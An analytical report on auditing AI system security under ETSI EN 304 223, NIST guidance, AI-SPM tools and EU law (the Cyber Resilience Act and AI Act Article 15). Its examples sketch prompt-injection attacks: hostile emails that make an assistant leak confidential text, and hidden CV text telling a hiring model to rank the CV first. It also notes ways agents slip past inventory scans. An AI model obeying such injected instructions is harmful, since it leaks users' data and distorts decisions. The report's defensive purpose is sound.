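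Provision 5.1.2-2 requires AI systems to be "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it does not specify which attacks, how skilled the attacker is, how many attempts the attacker gets or how many may succeed. Read strictly, it fails every assistant built on today's language models, since nobody knows how to make one that always resists prompt injection. It is probably meant to be read leniently, because provision 5.1.3-4 notes that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls in place. But then any company passes if it has thought about attacks and taken some precautions.

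ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) makes the provision easier to audit by describing a procedure. For a chatbot, it suggests modelling the threats and adding controls such as input validation against prompt injection. Developers should document each standard control and write test cases for it. An auditor can check whether a company took these steps, but a product can still be vulnerable after them, as EchoLeak showed.

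A real pass mark would be something like "at most one of these 500 hostile emails may extract confidential text". The emails would become outdated as attackers found new methods, and suppliers could tune their products to those 500 without making them much safer against others. But two auditors who ran the test on the same assistant would get similar results, which seems unlikely under the current wording.

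Other provisions leave room for judgement in smaller ways. Protections for confidential model weights have to be "proportionate", and organisations have to update their security training "regularly", which ETSI's guide interprets as anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

EN 304 223 requires security testing but only recommends that independent testers do it (5.2.5-2.1), so a developer can conform by testing its own product. ETSI may have made this a recommendation because small companies would struggle to pay for outside testers.

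Operators may also consider the cost of a control, in line with their own risk tolerance (5.1.3-1.3). Suppose the company recognises that a stranger's email could make its assistant leak documents. It might decide that having an employee approve every outgoing message would take too much staff time, and install a cheap filter instead. That may well be the right choice, since no company can afford every control. But a more cautious company could face the same risk, choose employee approval and get the same verdict from an auditor, because the standard sets no maximum level of risk.

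### Two provisions applied to the company's assistant

Provision 5.1.2-6 fills a gap in the NIST profile. When an AI system connects to other systems or data, the provision allows it only the permissions it needs to do its job and requires an assessment of the risk of granting them.

Suppose the company's assistant can read every employee's mail, open all shared folders and send email. The company lists its functions as answering questions about projects, summarising the user's mail and drafting replies. The auditor compares these functions with the assistant's permissions. To summarise an employee's mail, the assistant needs access only to that employee's mailbox. It can draft replies without permission to send them, and none of its functions involves the finance folder. The company removes the three unnecessary permissions. The auditor then logs in as an ordinary employee and checks that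 requests for the assistant to open a colleague's mailbox, open the finance folder and send a message all fail.

This is a good test, but the result depends on how the company describes the functions. If the company had written "help staff with any task", almost every permission would count as necessary. Even a well-chosen set of permissions can be dangerous. An assistant that summarises mail has to read strangers' messages alongside confidential ones, and an attack like EchoLeak needs little more than that access and a way to send the text out. The provision is weaker than the rule that an assistant should lose privileges while it handles a stranger's text.

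The second example is logging. Operators have to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents (5.4.2-1). For assistants that retrieve documents, ETSI's guide suggests also recording the search terms and the identifier of each document retrieved. Suppose an outsider sends the company 40 slightly different emails over a week, each trying to make the assistant put confidential text into a web address, and a filter blocks every attempt. With these records, an investigator could trace all 40 attempts to one sender and block that sender.

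Logs are only useful if somebody looks at them, and the standard only recommends analysing them (5.4.2-2). An auditor can test the logging by asking the assistant an unusual question and searching the log for it an hour later. To check whether anyone monitors the logs, the auditor could send a harmless email containing an obvious hidden instruction and see whether the security team calls, but the company would meet the logging requirement even if the team never did.

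### The companion specification, TS 104 216

ETSI has planned a separate document, TS 104 216, which the standard cites as guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. On 15 January 2026, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), a news item from the British technology trade association techUK, described the document as still in development. An article ETSI published in May covers the implementation guide and the standard's mappings to other frameworks but does not mention TS 104 216. It is unclear whether ETSI has since released TS 104 216 or whether the document will set a pass mark for provisions such as 5.1.2-2.

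Both ETSI's guide and the British one it grew out of exclude how to verify conformity. Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, explains in the British guide, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, that standards bodies have a separate process for writing assessment specifications and that the certification industry also has an important role. ETSI (2026) has also announced a report, TR 104 159, that applies the standard to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. Its main subjects include deepfakes, misinformation and copyright, so it may not help much with prompt injection.

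Without a shared specification, each certifier has to write its own criteria, and two certifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same assistant. They could also disagree about what counts as evidence. In one example in ETSI's guide, a small team can use a wiki page describing how it assesses risks instead of a formal risk management framework. That is reasonable for a team of five, but a certifier used to auditing banks might reject it. A buyer whose supplier claims to conform to EN 304 223 should ask who checked the claim and how they tested resistance to attacks.

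### Coverage compared with SP 800-218A

The European standard covers more stages of a system's life than NIST's SP 800-218A, while the NIST profile gives more detail on building models.

| Stage | EN 304 223 | SP 800-218A |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Need for the system, threat modelling, human oversight, permissions on other systems | Secure design of models and software, but no AI-specific limit on what a finished assistant can reach |
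| Development | Inventory, separate environments, supply chain, hashes, records of training data, testing | The same broad areas, with more on screening data and protecting weights and reward models |
| Deployment | Testing by the operator, information for users | Mostly out of scope |
| Maintenance | Updates and logs required; log analysis and retesting recommended | Logging inputs and outputs, scanning, retesting and fixing flaws in released models |
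| End of life | Secure disposal of data and models | Deciding in advance when to stop using a model |

The NIST profile gives specific advice on storing and monitoring model weights, while EN 304 223 requires "proportionate protections" for weights that could be confidential and sets general rules on access and tracking. A company that trains valuable models would learn more from the NIST profile, but EN 304 223 covers more of the work of a company that runs an assistant it bought.

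The two documents are compatible. The company in the example could follow NIST's recommendation to screen its old customer emails before training on them, and use the European provisions to decide what the finished assistant may open. ETSI has mapped the standard's requirements to NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile so that companies can reuse some of their evidence.

### Which controls to adopt first

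EN 304 223 has 49 provisions with requirements but does not indicate which matter most to a small company that wants to follow it. It uses "shall" for compulsory provisions and "should" for optional ones, but "shall" covers both publishing a disclosure policy and withstanding attacks. The provisions begin with staff training, which is unlikely to be the most effective place to start.

RAND's catalogue ranks the controls for each stage of the lifecycle by how much risk they could reduce. To produce the ranking, RAND took threats and vulnerabilities from the security community OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) and calculated a weighted sum.

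In the simplest version of such a method, each threat gets a weight for its importance, and a control's score is the total weight of the threats it addresses. Suppose prompt injection has a weight of 5, data poisoning 3, malicious packages 3 and model theft 2. Limiting access helps against prompt injection and model theft, so it scores 7. Checking the origin of data and packages helps against poisoning and malicious packages, so it scores 6. Then someone reads that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model and raises the weight of poisoning to 5. Checking origins now scores 8 and ranks first, although neither control stops attacks any better than before. These numbers are invented, and RAND's calculation covers many more threats, but any weighted sum depends on its weights in this way.

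The ranking therefore rests on expert judgement about which threats belong on the list, how serious each one is and which controls help against it. That judgement is useful, especially for new attacks with little history. Outcome data, meaning counts of break-ins at similar systems with and without a control, could give a different order, because staff might switch off a highly ranked control or attackers might find an easy way around it.

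Adding up weights can also mislead a company that already has some controls. If a filter stops nine out of ten injected emails, a second filter that catches the same nine adds nothing, yet a simple sum gives both full credit. RAND warns that an organisation's risks may vary with its threats and existing controls, and offers the order only as a starting point.

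## AI security posture management: what the tools inspect and what they miss

EN 304 223 requires companies to keep an inventory of their AI assets. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) tools automate part of the work of compiling it and noticing when it goes out of date. They continuously read the accounts where a company runs its software, so they can detect a dangerous change that an annual audit would miss for months.

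### Where the category came from

AI-SPM grew out of two kinds of cloud security tools that check a company's "posture", the industry's word for the general state of its defences. Cloud security posture management looks for unsafe settings, such as a server that anyone on the internet can reach. Data security posture management finds sensitive data and checks who can open it.

The cloud security company Wiz (2023) announced its AI-SPM product on 16 November 2023 as an addition to its existing platform. Wiz's later guide, *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)*, claims that the company coined the term, which may well be true, though Wiz has an interest in saying so. Palo Alto Networks, a competitor, released its own version the following summer, and its *AI-SPM Now Generally Available* (2024) still called AI-SPM an "emerging category".

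Many more vendors have adopted the label since then, but they don't agree on what it covers. Kovrr's *AI Security Posture Management* (2026) finds four functions in most definitions: listing AI systems, tracing which data reaches them, detecting unsafe settings, and combining the findings to identify possible attacks. The products otherwise differ, partly because vendors build on what they already sell. Wiz and Palo Alto Networks started with cloud accounts. Snyk, which sells tools for checking code, uses a wider definition that includes prompt injection, data poisoning and hallucinations (false statements that a model produces). Kovrr advises buyers to ask whether a product can find AI that employees use in a browser, as Kovrr's own product can.

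### From reading an account to tracking a repair

Suppose the company in the running example hosts its assistant in a cloud account and has trained the model further on old customer emails. Vendors' documentation describes how a tool would inspect this system, but it is not evidence of how well the tool works.

The company first gives the tool read access to its cloud accounts, and sometimes to its code repositories. The tool can then retrieve a list of everything in each account from the cloud provider. Vendors call this approach "agentless" because the company does not have to install a program, or agent, on every machine. The term does not refer to AI agents.

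The tool builds an inventory from the provider's answers. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* lists models, agents, training datasets and endpoints, the addresses where other programs send questions to a model. The tool also records AI software packages in an "AI bill of materials", a version of the SBOM. When attackers compromise a popular package, as they did with LiteLLM in 2026, the company can use this record to quickly find which of its systems use the package. Wiz's product also lets staff mark each AI technology as approved, unwanted or unreviewed.

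Next, the tool maps who and what can reach each item. The assistant logs in to other systems through a service account, an identity for a program instead of a person. The assistant needs only two of the company's 60 shared folders, but the developers gave this account access to all of them during testing and never removed it.

The tool then compares the settings with its rules. Wiz says its built-in rules flag problems such as a model endpoint without encryption or a data scientist's online workspace with a public internet address. Palo Alto Networks lets customers add their own rules, so the company in our example could forbid any AI system to open the finance folder. A built-in rule flags the storage bucket (a cloud container for files) that holds the company's old customer emails, because anyone with the bucket's address can read them.

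The service account's access to 60 folders is harder to assess. Kovrr points out that posture can only be judged against a target, and that most discussion of AI-SPM barely mentions the target. A tool can report that the account can open 60 folders, and it may report that the assistant has used only two. But unless someone has written down what the assistant is for, the tool cannot determine whether access to the other 58 is a mistake.

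A finding can look minor until the tool combines it with others. Suppose the assistant's server also has an outdated package with a known flaw. An attacker who exploits the flaw could use the service account to open all 60 folders. Vendors call this an attack path. From it, the company can see that updating the package or reducing the account's access would break the path, and that doing both would be safer.

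A large company may get thousands of findings, so the tool ranks them. Palo Alto Networks ranks them by the sensitivity of the data, which would put the bucket of customer emails above an unencrypted test system full of invented names. In *Implementing AI Security with Cortex Cloud AI-SPM*, it promises a ranking by "actual business impact". Kovrr doubts that a posture score can provide this, because the score measures how far the settings are from the intended ones, not what a failure would cost.

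Finally, someone has to close the bucket and reduce the service account's access, and the next scan should confirm both repairs. The tool cannot make anyone do this work. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) proposes a procedure for coding agents in which a named owner handles each excessive permission and someone verifies the repair. The paper predicts that this will lead to more verified repairs and shorter exposure than when staff only respond to alerts, but leaves those predictions for later studies to test.

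### Two exposures at AI developers

In January 2025 Wiz reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held chat histories and secret keys. An exposed database is about the easiest flaw for a posture tool to detect, provided that the company has connected the tool to the account that holds the database.

The other case, which Wiz mentions in its launch post, is less clear. AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data by putting a sharing link in a public code repository. The link opened a whole storage account instead of only the files they meant to share. A tool that searched the repository for leaked keys and links could have caught this, but one that read only the storage account's settings might have missed it, because the cloud provider kept no central list of such links.

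Wiz found both exposures from outside, and an attacker could have done the same. The two cases show that capable AI developers make simple mistakes of the kind these tools look for, but not how often a company that has such a tool still makes them. Wiz also has a commercial reason to publicise the cases.

### What can remain after a clean scan

Suppose the company makes both repairs and the next scan finds nothing. A customer then sends a contract that contains a prompt injection, and an employee saves it in one of the two permitted folders. The posture tool flags nothing, because the company approved every permission involved.

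The earlier repairs still help, since the attacker can now reach two folders instead of 60. David C advises limiting the damage in this way, and doing so may be the best argument for using AI-SPM against attacks that the tools cannot detect.

A model that was poisoned before the company downloaded it can also pass a scan if the company stores it in an encrypted, private bucket with a short list of authorised readers. Palo Alto Networks advertises that its product detects data poisoning risks. A posture tool can plausibly detect conditions that make poisoning easy, such as a training folder that outsiders can edit, but finding 250 malicious emails among the legitimate ones in that folder is much harder.

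Kovrr adds that cloud-based tools, like their predecessors, are built on the assumption that everything worth checking sits in an account the company owns. Nothing appears in that account when an employee pastes a customer list into a public chatbot, or when a supplier switches on an AI feature in a product the company already uses. EchoLeak and the later Copilot flaws were in a service that Microsoft runs, so a customer's scan of its own cloud would not have found them.

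Two other kinds of security work cover some of these gaps, and vendors sometimes sell them under the same label:

| | Posture check | Runtime filtering | Pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously, by reading settings | As each message goes in or out | Before launch, and ideally after major changes |
| What it might find in the example | The assistant's account can open the finance folder | An incoming email contains an obvious hidden instruction | Three of 200 hostile emails extract confidential text |
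| What it can easily miss | An attack that uses approved access | An attack in unfamiliar wording | A permission that someone adds after the test |

These categories can overlap in a single product. Palo Alto Networks, for example, says in its documentation that its product also blocks data theft in progress, which is runtime protection. A buyer who hears that an AI-SPM product "stops attacks" should ask which function does so, because a good filter is not evidence of a good configuration check.

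### Listing AI systems that nobody registered

Every later step depends on the inventory because a tool cannot check a system that is not on it. The problem is growing because employees can now build their own AI agents, programs that let a model take actions such as running commands. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) quotes one vendor's estimate that security teams know of roughly a third of their organisation's AI. The vendor sells products for finding the rest, so the figure deserves some caution.

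Commercial agents are fairly easy to find. Canale and Soulis examined a Windows laptop with the coding agent Claude Code installed and found many kinds of traces, including installed packages, configuration folders and a record of recent activity. A home-made agent written as a short Python script left only a connection to an AI company's servers and a command window that the script had opened. An ordinary software inventory would have listed only Python.

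Behaviour alone does not identify such a script either, because many harmless programs also connect to a server and run commands, for example when a developer installs a package. Canale and Soulis therefore built a detector that also checks whether the server belongs to a known AI service. They tested it five times on each of 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads. Three of the workloads were copies of the agents, but connected to services without AI.

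| Method | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection that runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| The detector by Canale and Soulis | 12, counting agents found in most runs | 0 |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because Canale and Soulis wrote both the detector and the test, and changed two of the detector's rules after earlier versions failed on some of these cases. They disclose this and call the test too small to rank detectors. When they repeated it with administrator rights, the detector missed one of the 12 agents in all five runs. It also missed three extra agents designed to be difficult: one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a separate Linux environment on the same laptop.

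Periodic scans can miss scripts that run only briefly. In normal use this detector runs once an hour, so it has about an 8% chance of catching a script that runs for five minutes at a random time. If the script runs once a day, the detector has about an 82% chance of catching it at least once in 20 working days. That's fairly good for an inventory but poor for stopping an attack. If the scan always starts on the hour, a script that always starts at ten past could escape detection indefinitely.

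This test covered laptops, while most AI-SPM products scan cloud accounts. Cloud inventories are probably more complete because the provider keeps a full list of what it rents out, but they would still miss a script on a laptop.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The research literature seems to contain no independent test of an AI-SPM product that reports how many flaws the product finds and how many of its alerts are false, partly because realistic test systems are hard to get. Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg explain in *Open Security Benchmark* (2026) that real corporate environments are private, involve many suppliers and contain cross-referenced data, and that no shared public copy exists. The three, who work for a security company, have built artificial organisations to fill this gap. Their benchmark measures how well AI agents answer questions about a company's security. It does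 not test AI-SPM products, though someone could perhaps adapt it to do so.

The closest evidence comes from tools for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines. In *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) collected 79 security recommendations and wrote configuration files that each broke exactly one. They ran ten scanners on these files with default settings. The best detected 54% of the 79 problems and the worst 24%.

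Of the 79 problems, 26 concerned access rights and service accounts, such as the assistant's access to 60 folders. The best scanner found 12 of these, or 46%, and one scanner found none. (These figures come from the paper's table, but according to its text no scanner exceeded 40%.) If AI-SPM products did no better, a company that relied on one tool would miss more than half of such problems.

The share of false alarms also varied between scanners. The paper gives each scanner a score that combines the share of problems it found with the share of its alerts that were correct. These scores imply that nearly all the alerts from the two best scanners were correct, compared with only about 55% of those from Kubescape, even though it had the most rules.

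The scanners also prioritized problems differently. For 20 of the problems, the highest and lowest severity ratings differed by at least five points on a ten-point scale. One scanner gave 0.1 to a missing setting that would stop a program from changing its own files, while another gave it 9.5. Ratings for access rights were closer, with an average gap of 2.6 points.

These results may understate how well commercial AI-SPM tools perform. Krieger and colleagues left out purely proprietary tools, and the scanners read only configuration files, not the running system. A product with access to the cloud account has more information. However, each test file had a single flaw in an otherwise secure setup. A real account is messier, which could make false alarms more common.

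Studies of other scanners suggest something similar. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) compared three tools that look for known flaws in software packages, which is roughly the purpose of an AI bill of materials. Of 80.7 million distinct findings, 66.8% came from only one tool and 2.7% from all three. Nobody checked all the findings by hand, so a finding from a single tool could be a flaw the other two missed or a false alarm.

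*After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners that check add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. The scanners disagreed on 38% of the add-ons that all three had checked (23,702 of 61,990). A company that blocked every add-on that any scanner flagged would block many harmless ones, but if it blocked only those that all three flagged, it would probably let some malicious ones through.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) helps to explain which checks work on servers that give agents access to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The researchers labelled a sample of 294 of their own scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% to be correct. The figure was 79% to 93% for simple patterns, such as a package with no fixed version number, but only 17% to 24% for findings that depended on how the program later used a value.

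AI-SPM rules probably divide in the same way. Whether a bucket is public has a definite answer, but whether an assistant should be able to send email depends on its purpose, whose text it reads and what else it can open. A vendor could truthfully report excellent accuracy on hundreds of simple rules even if its product did badly on the few questions that matter most for prompt injection.

### IBM's 92% and the missing comparison group

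Vendors often support their case with figures from IBM's annual study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications (IBM, 2026). The most common causes were unsafe cloud settings (27%) and compromised applications, plug-ins or connections between programs (also 27%). AI-SPM tools look for unsafe cloud settings, so the finding suggests that at least part of what they inspect is relevant.

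IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) is the source of the most quoted figure, that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach "lacked proper AI access controls". ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) explains that these controls are multi-factor authentication and role-based permissions. Kiteworks, which sells governance software, presents the figure in *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) as partial proof that poor governance drives up the cost of breaches.

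The 92% figure cannot show this without a comparison group. If nearly every company lacks the controls, nearly every breached company will lack them too, even if the controls are useless. To measure the association, researchers would need to know how many similar companies without an AI breach lacked the controls.

The odds ratio is a common measure of the association between lacking the controls and having an AI breach. Among companies with an AI breach, 92% lacked the controls, so the odds of lacking them were 92 to 8, or 11.5. Dividing this by the same odds for companies without an AI breach gives the odds ratio. A value of 1 means no association, and a higher value means companies without the controls were more likely to have had an AI breach.

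| Companies without an AI breach that lacked the controls | Their odds of lacking them | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 3 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 11.5 |

The same 92% is therefore compatible with controls that seem to help a great deal, barely help or even do harm. IBM's study included only organisations that had suffered a breach, so it has no data on unbreached companies for the first column. Even so, IBM (2025) claimed that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached", based on the previous edition, in which the figure was 97%.

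Two other figures partly solve this problem. IBM also reports that only 40% of all the organisations in the 2026 sample used access controls on AI models and data, so about 60% did not. ComplexDiscovery reports that 21% had an AI incident. Out of 100 organisations, 21 would have had an AI incident, and about 19 of those would have lacked the controls. That leaves about 41 without controls among the other 79, or 52%. The odds of lacking controls would be almost 11 times as high among organisations with an AI incident as among those without one.

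This supports IBM's claim more than critics of the 92% might expect, but the evidence is still weak. The two figures may come from differently worded questions. People whose AI system has just suffered a breach are also more likely to conclude that its controls were not "proper". Only about ten organisations in the comparison had the controls and suffered an AI breach anyway. The other 79% had all suffered some other kind of breach, so they may differ from companies that had none.

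The previous edition of IBM's report, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), warns that its sampling was not scientific, so margins of error and statistical inferences do not apply. Each edition also uses a different set of organisations, so the fall from 97% to 92% does not show that any organisation improved its controls.

Even a reliable odds ratio of 11 could reflect a selection effect, since a company that restricts access to its models probably also installs updates promptly and trains its staff.

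The ratio would also be evidence for access controls. An AI-SPM tool helps only if it finds the missing controls and someone adds them. Suppose a tool detects 46% of access problems, like the best Kubernetes scanner, and staff fix 80% of those before an attacker arrives. The company would then remove about 37% of its access problems, which could easily be worth the price but is much less than a buyer might expect from the 92%.

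Vendors and their customers could get better evidence fairly cheaply. A company with 200 cloud accounts could switch the tool on in 100 of them, chosen at random. Six months later, testers who did not know which accounts had the tool could search all 200 for open storage and excessive permissions. The company could then compare the number of flaws in each group, since there would probably be plenty to count, while break-ins would be too rare to compare.

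## Mandatory conformity assessment under EU law

Companies are not legally required to follow the NIST profile or EN 304 223, or to buy AI-SPM products, but some security requirements are mandatory under EU product law. From 11 December 2027, anyone selling most kinds of software or connected hardware in the EU will first have to show that the product meets a list of security requirements. A separate law, the AI Act, sets security requirements for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring.

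### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect, even indirectly, to a device or network. It covers products supplied commercially in the EU, including free ones if the supplier makes money from them in another way. Medical devices, cars and aircraft have their own rules.

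The act covers processing on a remote server if a product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the server's software or is responsible for its design. A phone app and the manufacturer's server behind it therefore count as one product. Software that customers use only over the internet generally falls under another law, the NIS 2 Directive, which regulates the security of organisations. Many AI assistants run mostly on remote servers, so their suppliers will have to work out whether the act applies to them.

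### Requirements for products and updates

A manufacturer must use a risk assessment to decide which of 13 security properties apply to the product. These include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, encryption where relevant, and logs of important activity. The product may process only the data it needs for its intended purpose, which should rule out an assistant that can read 60 folders but needs only two. As with EN 304 223, though, a vaguely described purpose could justify almost any access.

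Eight further requirements cover how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. It must draw up an SBOM, test the product regularly, fix flaws without delay and publish information about them after the fix. Security updates must be free and, where technically feasible, separate from new features. A customer who distrusts a new AI feature should therefore not have to accept it to get a security fix. Support must last at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time.

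Products must also go on sale "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The rule makes sense for an outdated package with a published flaw, but it is unclear how it applies to prompt injection. As with EN 304 223's provision on withstanding attacks, a strict reading would rule out every assistant that reads strangers' email. A supplier might argue that the requirement doesn't fit this kind of product. In such cases EU lawmakers suggest other measures, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users. Regulators will have to decide whether a warning is enough.

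The maximum fine for breaking these requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €600 million, so a company that sells €30 million a year could in theory be fined half its annual sales. Authorities must take a company's size into account, which makes that outcome unlikely. They can also order a product off the market, which may worry a supplier more than the fine.

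### Which products need an outside assessor

*EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) notes that manufacturers can do the conformity assessment themselves for most products. The rules are stricter for products whose main function appears on one of the act's lists.

| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most software, including an ordinary office assistant | The manufacturer |
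| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems, smart home assistants | The manufacturer, if it fully applies suitable official standards or certification schemes; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An outside body, or a European certification scheme if the Commission makes one compulsory |

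A manufacturer that assesses its own product compiles technical documentation, including the risk assessment and test reports. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which for software can appear on a website.

Under EU law, the manufacturer of an ordinary product signs a statement about its own work, as suppliers did under the withdrawn US attestation scheme, and nobody outside the company has to examine the product before it goes on sale. But the EU also requires the manufacturer to keep the documentation for at least ten years and give it to authorities on request. Authorities must carry out coordinated checks of selected kinds of product, and inspectors may buy them under a false identity. A dishonest supplier is therefore more likely to be caught than under the US scheme.

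The outside assessors are called notified bodies because national authorities notify the Commission of the organisations they have approved. A notified body can examine the product's design and test samples, or it can approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, which is closer to an ISO/IEC 27001 audit.

Buyers may find it hard to tell these cases apart. The CE marking carries a notified body's number only if that body approved the quality system, so a product that a notified body tested can have the same plain marking as one that nobody outside the company has checked. The declaration of conformity names any notified body involved, but the detailed report from a product examination stays confidential unless the manufacturer agrees to release it.

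### Reports since September 2026

Manufacturers' duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026, fifteen months before the other requirements take effect. It includes products that were already on sale. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines:

- Within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
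- Within 72 hours, it sends general information and an initial assessment.
- For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For an incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour report.

Manufacturers submit the reports through a single online platform, which was live by 14 September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). There do not seem to be published figures yet on how many reports they have sent. ENISA has until September 2028 to produce its first report on trends for a group of national authorities. It must also include relevant findings in its wider report on the state of cybersecurity in the EU.

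Future figures will leave out many serious flaws because manufacturers do not have to report vulnerabilities that researchers find in good faith and no attacker has used. EchoLeak and the later Copilot flaws would not have counted for this reason. A malicious update like the one from SolarWinds, however, would count as a severe incident.

The fifteen months of early reporting could still give researchers a useful baseline for comparing how often attackers exploited products before and after December 2027. The number of reports may well rise at first as manufacturers get better at noticing attacks, so the comparison would work best for companies that already monitored their products closely in 2026.

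### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies some AI systems as high-risk based on how they are used. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for example through backup systems. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider also has to reduce the risk that it trains on its own biased outputs.

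The cybersecurity part of Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not name prompt injection, but an email that hijacks an assistant fits the description of an attempt to alter its outputs. Article 15 is much more specific about AI than the Cyber Resilience Act but, like the NIST profile and EN 304 223, it sets no pass mark.

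These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI used as a safety component in products with their own EU safety laws.

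A product can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires, it counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provider must address Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements separately. Lawmakers also expect the risk assessment for such a product to consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, so a provider should not be able to satisfy Article 15 with a purely conventional security review.

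The AI Act normally determines who assesses a product that falls under both it and the Cyber Resilience Act. Products on the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter lists are an exception. For example, if a firewall were also a high-risk AI system that its maker could assess alone under the AI Act, a notified body would still have to assess its cybersecurity.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

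Both laws describe goals in general terms and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard for particular legal requirements. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity.

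Manufacturers can use other methods, but they have to describe them in the technical documentation and justify them without the presumption of conformity. If they choose another method for a class I product, such as a browser, they also have to pay a notified body to assess the product.

EN 304 223 does not appear to give this presumption under either law, since its catalogue entry does not link it to any EU regulation. A supplier could list the standard in the technical documentation as a specification it followed, which might help persuade an inspector, but the inspector would not have to accept it as proof.

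The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the standard came out on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 others are in preparation. The first standard sets general principles for managing security from design to decommissioning, and later ones will cover particular products, such as browsers and password managers. The announcement does not mention an Official Journal reference, and the standard gives no presumption of conformity without one.

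The equivalent for the cybersecurity part of Article 15 is prEN 18282, a draft standard on cybersecurity for AI systems from the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. A supplier planning for the AI Act should follow that draft more closely than EN 304 223, though much of the work for one would probably help with the other.

### The company's assistant under both laws

The company's obligations depend on whether it sells the assistant and what people use it for.

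| Situation | Cyber Resilience Act | Article 15 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company builds the assistant for its own staff, to search documents and draft email | Probably does not apply, because the company does not supply it to anyone else | Does not apply, because this use is not high-risk |
| It sells the same assistant with a desktop app | Applies; the company assesses the product itself | Does not apply |
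| It uses the assistant internally to rank job applicants | Probably does not apply | Applies; the company assesses the system itself |
| It sells a version that ranks job applicants | Applies; the AI Act's procedure covers both laws | Applies; the company assesses the system itself |

The third row differs from the first because the AI Act also covers systems that a company develops for its own use. The company cannot use the shortcut between the two laws, which applies only to products under the Cyber Resilience Act, so it has to show directly that the assistant meets Article 15.

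If a company bought a general assistant and then used it to rank applicants, the company could become the provider under the AI Act, because it would have changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one. A manager could cause this with a few prompts, perhaps without telling the legal department.

None of the four situations requires an outside assessor. This is surprising for the hiring assistant, which reads documents from applicants with a strong interest in the result. An applicant could hide white text in a CV instructing the model to rank that CV first. Article 15 requires suitable measures against such attacks, but the company decides whether its measures are good enough, at least until an authority investigates.

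The second row also depends on technical details. If customers used the assistant only through a website, it would probably count as an online service and fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. If the desktop app relied on a rented model, the supplier's servers might fall outside the assessment too, because the company did not design them and is not responsible for their design. The assessment could then omit the model, which is the component that prompt injection exploits. A careful company would include the model in its risk assessment anyway, since the app is useless without it.

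### When the model changes after assessment

Conformity assessment was developed for products such as lifts and toys, which mostly stay the same after they leave the factory. The company's assistant might get a new model, a new data source and several new abilities in a single year.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product's compliance must be checked again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. EU lawmakers explain that a security fix usually does not count, and neither does a minor change such as adding a menu language. A new feature can count if it increases risk in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee.

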